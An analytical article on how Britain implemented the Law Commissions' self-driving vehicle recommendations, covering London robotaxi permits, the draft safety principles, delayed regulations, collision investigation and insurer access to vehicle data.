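The permit route opened in May 2026, but nobody was using it by early September. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026) reports that the cars run by the British developer Wayve and the ride-hailing company Uber had private hire licences instead, so they legally needed a human driver. They still carried licensed drivers at the start of November, according to EconoTimes' *Khan Seeks More Robotaxi Powers; London Assembly Urges TfL Fleet Cap* (2026).

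The main objection in London is about who controls the permits. The transport committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor, took up the question in October in *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026). EconoTimes reported that the committee wants Transport for London, the capital's transport authority, to issue and withdraw permits and to limit fleet sizes under regulations planned for 2027. At present the authority can refuse consent, but the minister decides whether to grant a permit. The Commissions had suggested that permit conditions might cap the number of vehicles, so the committee mostly disagrees with the existing scheme over who should set the cap.

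The government weakened the proposed accessibility panel more. The Commissions wanted the Act to create the panel, with members from the Equality and Human Rights Commission, groups representing disabled and older people, and industry (63). Under recommendation 61, a minister could have granted a permit only if the panel thought the service was likely to add to knowledge about serving older and disabled passengers.

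The government said it "fully" supported a panel to sign off permits but saw no need to put it in legislation "for the moment". It promised an identical panel in time for the start of the permit scheme, which began in May 2026. The Act does not mention the panel, but section 87 requires the minister to "have regard to" whether a permit would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers. Permit holders must also publish reports on how they meet those passengers' needs.

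A minister could therefore permit a service even after concluding that it would provide no evidence about accessibility. A later government could also abolish the panel or ignore its advice without going back to Parliament. The reporting duty is a partial safeguard, but it applies only after a permit is granted. The permit route was still unused in early September 2026, so there was no permitted service from which to judge how much weight ministers would give to accessibility.

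## What happened to the questions the government left for later?

The biggest question the government left open in August 2022 was how safe a self-driving vehicle has to be. Parliament has since set a minimum in the 2024 Act, but ministers can't authorise any vehicle until both Houses approve a fuller statement of safety principles. The government plans to put that statement to Parliament in 2027. Most of the other postponed proposals depend on regulations that ministers have yet to make.

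### How safe is safe enough?

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission consulted on whether a self-driving vehicle should be as safe as a competent and careful human driver, as safe as a driver who never causes a crash through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who replied agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but opinions were otherwise divided. The Commissions left the choice to ministers, because it depends on how much risk the public will accept, and recommended a law requiring the Secretary of State to publish a safety standard.

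In its August 2022 response, the government proposed the standard of a "competent and careful" driver. It regarded this as safer than the average driver, since the average includes tired, distracted and drunk drivers. It consulted for eight weeks and received 74 replies, five of them duplicates or blank. Another three gave too little information to classify, according to the Department for Transport's *Self-driving vehicles* (2024), the government's formal reply to the consultation. Officials rated 56% of the remaining 66 as in favour, 39% as against and 5% as neutral.

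The question was open-ended, so these percentages depend on how officials interpreted each reply. Among organisations, 73% supported the proposal, which implies that only about a third of individuals did. Some opponents wanted a tougher standard, and others had understood the proposal to be weaker than the government intended. None thought the standard was too strict. The road safety body PACTS welcomed the consultation but opposed any shortcut on safety to speed up deployment.

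The government kept its standard of a competent and careful driver. It argued that a stricter standard could hold back the technology and the safety improvements it might bring, and that the public would not accept a looser one. Many respondents on both sides had asked what a competent and careful driver does, and the government left that to the statement of safety principles.

Section 2 of the 2024 Act goes further than the 2022 proposal. Ministers must frame the principles so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and so that Britain's roads are safer with these vehicles than without them. Vehicles could meet the first requirement without doing much to meet the second. If cheap self-driving taxis mostly replaced bus journeys, for example, there would be more cars on the road and possibly more crashes, even if each car drove well.

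The first statement needs a vote in both Houses. Later revisions take effect after 40 days unless either House objects, so a minister will find it easier to change the standard than to introduce it.

The government published a draft on 17 June 2026, after a call for evidence the previous summer. The draft set the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, the lowest level the Act allows. In the consultation paper, the government said that nobody had produced a measurable definition of a higher standard, and that a draft United Nations regulation, which could come into force in early 2027, uses almost the same wording as the British proposal. It also expected extra national requirements to delay deployment.

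Some respondents to the call for evidence thought the "careful and competent" standard was unambitious for machines that don't get tired or drunk. A DG Cities survey of public attitudes suggested that a higher standard could significantly increase support for the vehicles. The department's research in six workshops found moderate support for "careful and competent", especially once participants understood that it meant better than average. Some participants suggested the advanced driving test as a benchmark.

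The department also cited figures from Waymo, an American robotaxi company. Over 56.7 million miles with no human at the wheel, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. This is good evidence that a well-developed system can beat the average driver, though it comes from one company on American roads. It also partly supports those who wanted a higher standard, since the best companies may already exceed the one in the draft. A new entrant might find the draft standard hard to meet.

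Most of the draft's ten principles describe how a vehicle should behave. It should follow traffic law and the Highway Code, stay under control, anticipate hazards, adapt to the weather and drive predictably. It should take particular care around people such as cyclists and children, respond to the emergency services and stay within the limits of its design. Its developers should allow for local conditions. The remaining principle is that automated vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group.

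An examiner can test a vehicle's behaviour before it goes on sale, much as in a driving test. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has worked with the Vehicle Certification Agency to adapt its examiners' methods for self-driving vehicles. The department rejected a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Small British fleets would not produce enough data for a reliable comparison, and crash statistics would arrive too late to inform the first authorisations.

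These objections to a numerical target are reasonable, but they don't show that vehicles which behave like careful drivers will together be as safe as careful drivers. The department believes they will be, and only experience on the road can confirm it. Under section 38, ministers must assess the fleet's performance every year. ITS UK's *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) supported the draft on behalf of the transport technology industry, but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements.

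The draft does not cover the handover of control from a car to its user-in-charge, which worried many respondents to the Commissions' third consultation. The department plans to cover it in other regulations. Section 7 requires those regulations to give the person enough time to take over and to make sure the car handles the situation safely if nobody does.

The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed on 9 September 2026. The transport minister Simon Lightwood (2026) had told Parliament in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* that the final statement would come before it in 2027, subject to the consultation's outcome.

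### A separate Act and a later timetable

In August 2022 the government expected to legislate through a Transport Bill in the 2022-23 parliamentary session and to complete the framework by 2025. The session ended without that bill. Ministers introduced a separate Automated Vehicles Bill in the House of Lords on 8 November 2023, and it became law on 20 May 2024. By then they were aiming to complete the framework in 2026. In 2025 the next government moved the target to the second half of 2027. The law firm CMS still gave that date in July 2026 in *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

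The Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, gave the same target in February 2026 in the Ministry of Justice's *Report on the implementation of Law Commission recommendations* (2026). He listed the automated vehicles project among those "in the process of implementation", separately from those the government had finished. His report describes a programme of consultations and regulations, with the statement of safety principles and the rest of the framework to follow in 2027. This is a more cautious description than Lord Hendy's, and a more accurate one, because most of the Act still has no practical effect:

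| Part of the 2024 Act | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Tampering with self-driving equipment and fitting unsuitable software (sections 55 and 56) | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Passenger permits (most of Part 5) | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Power to require information about traffic restrictions from the authorities that make them (section 93) | In force since 15 May 2026 |
| Restricted marketing terms (section 78) | Regulations take effect on 7 January 2027 |
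| Safety principles, authorisation, operator licensing and in-use regulation (Part 1) | Planned for 2027 |
| Independent incident investigation (Part 3, Chapter 2) | Awaiting regulations |

Digital Policy Alert's *Sections 55 and 56 of Automated Vehicles Act entered into force* gives the January date, and a separate entry on the site lists the May provisions. The marketing regulations restrict eight terms, including "driverless", "self-driving" and "drive itself", according to the law firm Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026). A carmaker can still write "autonomous emergency braking" if it does not suggest that the whole car drives itself.

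The government started the permit scheme without section 84, which covers civil sanctions for breaking the permit rules. A minister can change, suspend or withdraw a permit, but cannot yet fine its holder.

There is also no maximum fine for the companies behind authorised vehicles. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, asked whether the limit should depend on a company's turnover. It also asked about a fixed limit, with options from under £10 million to more than £25 million. The call closed on 5 March 2026, and the government had not published its response by late July.

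Meanwhile, the government is allowing some services to start early. On 22 May 2026 it opened applications for a pilot scheme for services that resemble taxis, private hire cars and buses. It intends to use the driving examiners' new methods to assess vehicles for commercial pilots. Companies may therefore carry passengers in driverless vehicles before Parliament has approved the principles for judging whether such vehicles are safe. The pilots should also produce some of the British evidence that the department lacks.

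### Investigating collisions

The Commissions wanted independent specialists to investigate serious collisions involving self-driving vehicles (recommendation 32). The government accepted this in 2022 and promised a Road Safety Investigation Branch that would look into collisions of all kinds.

Ministers later dropped the larger plan. Guy Opperman, then the roads minister, confirmed this to the Victims' Commissioner in his *Letter from Minister for Roads and Local Transport* (2024). He wrote that the department needed to focus on future technologies and would create a capability to investigate only incidents involving automated vehicles. This still met the Commissions' recommendation, which had not depended on a branch for all road users.

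Under the Act, inspectors will look for the causes of an incident without assigning blame. The Department for Transport has modelled their role on the branches that investigate air, marine and rail accidents. They will make non-binding recommendations but will not be able to impose sanctions. The in-use regulator can impose sanctions but will not be able to obtain the inspectors' evidence, so an engineer who admits a mistake to an inspector has less reason to fear a fine.

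The inspectors will be civil servants appointed by the Secretary of State, who also authorises the vehicles. If a crash raised doubts about an authorisation, the inspectors might have to criticise a decision by the minister who appointed them. The department says it will protect their independence in regulations, which it has not yet made.

The Department for Transport revived the proposal for a wider branch in January 2026, when its *Road Safety Strategy* included a "data-led" version for Great Britain. This branch would study patterns of collisions and injuries instead of individual incidents. Highways Magazine's *Official figures show patchy progress road safety* reported in summer 2026 that the department could not give a launch date and planned to start consulting road safety groups in the autumn.

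### Road rules and ethics

Progress has been less visible on two proposed advisory bodies: a collaborative forum on how road rules should apply to self-driving vehicles (recommendation 31) and a committee on ethics and safety. The Act does not establish either, and the Lord Chancellor did not mention them in his account of the implementation programme. There is no known announcement that either has started work.

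The questions a forum or committee might have considered are still open. For example, a self-driving car might be able to let an ambulance through only by mounting the pavement. Under the draft principles, the car should obey traffic law and also respond safely to the emergency services, but the principles do not specify which takes priority. It should also minimise risk to its occupants and to other road users, but the principles do not explain what it should do when protecting one group endangers the other. Ministers could answer such questions in later guidance, but without a forum or committee, companies may have to make many of these choices themselves first.

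### Product liability and data for insurers

In 2022 the government made no firm commitment to the general review of product liability law that the Commissions had called for in recommendation 71. The task has since passed to the Law Commission itself, whose 14th Programme, launched on 4 September 2025, includes a project on product liability.

The review matters because an insurer that has paid a victim can try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. A claim against the manufacturer may rely on the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which Parliament passed long before carmakers sent software updates to cars already on the road. If the law is unclear about faulty software, the insurer may struggle to recover its money, and premiums may rise to cover the risk. Victims should still receive compensation while the Law Commission reviews the law.

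Insurers also need to know whether the car was driving itself. Suppose a woman breaks her arm when her car hits a wall. If the self-driving feature was on and caused the crash, her insurer owes her compensation and may try to recover the money from the company behind the feature. If she was driving, an ordinary policy may pay for the car but not for her injury, unless she bought extra cover.

Recommendation 73 was that vehicles should record the time and place whenever the self-driving feature switches on or off, asks the person to take over or detects a collision. Companies would keep the data for 39 months, which covers the three years in which an injured person can normally sue, plus three months to deal with a late claim. Under recommendation 74, they would have a legal duty to give insurers the data needed to settle claims fairly.

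The Act does not contain that duty. Section 14 allows ministers to require companies to share information with insurers, provided the rules state the purpose. In its call for evidence, the department said it accepted recommendation 74 and would "consider mandating" disclosure where necessary. Without a requirement, insurers would have to negotiate access with the companies that hold the data, which might be the same companies they wanted to claim against.

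The department is also considering the 39-month period. The draft international guidelines do not say how long companies must keep the data, so Britain would need its own rule. Storage costs money and uses energy, but the basic record is only a short line of text for each event. Location records raise privacy concerns, though insurers point out that German law already requires location data. Companies have told the department they would want guidance on consent if disclosure became compulsory.

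### Who controls driverless services in London?

The dispute over passenger permits in London is part of a wider dispute about local control. In its October 2026 report, the London Assembly Transport Committee points out that the government also decides who may test self-driving vehicles in the capital, and that Transport for London has no say in this.

The committee's safety concerns relate to the question the Commissions left to ministers. In evidence to the committee, Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless services arrived there, questioned the companies' safety claims. Its members were not convinced that results from American cities would apply to London's more complex roads. They had also heard about vehicles hesitating, making unexpected manoeuvres and interacting poorly with emergency services.

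Private hire drivers told the committee that they feared for their livelihoods. The department had left this subject out of the Commissions' terms of reference. The committee wants Transport for London to seek funding and a fair transition for the drivers.

National control would spare companies from having to satisfy different safety rules in each city, but an authority that knows a city's bus routes and busy junctions is better placed to judge how many driverless taxis its streets can take. Transport for London has promised guidance on when it will consent to a service, but has not given a publication date.
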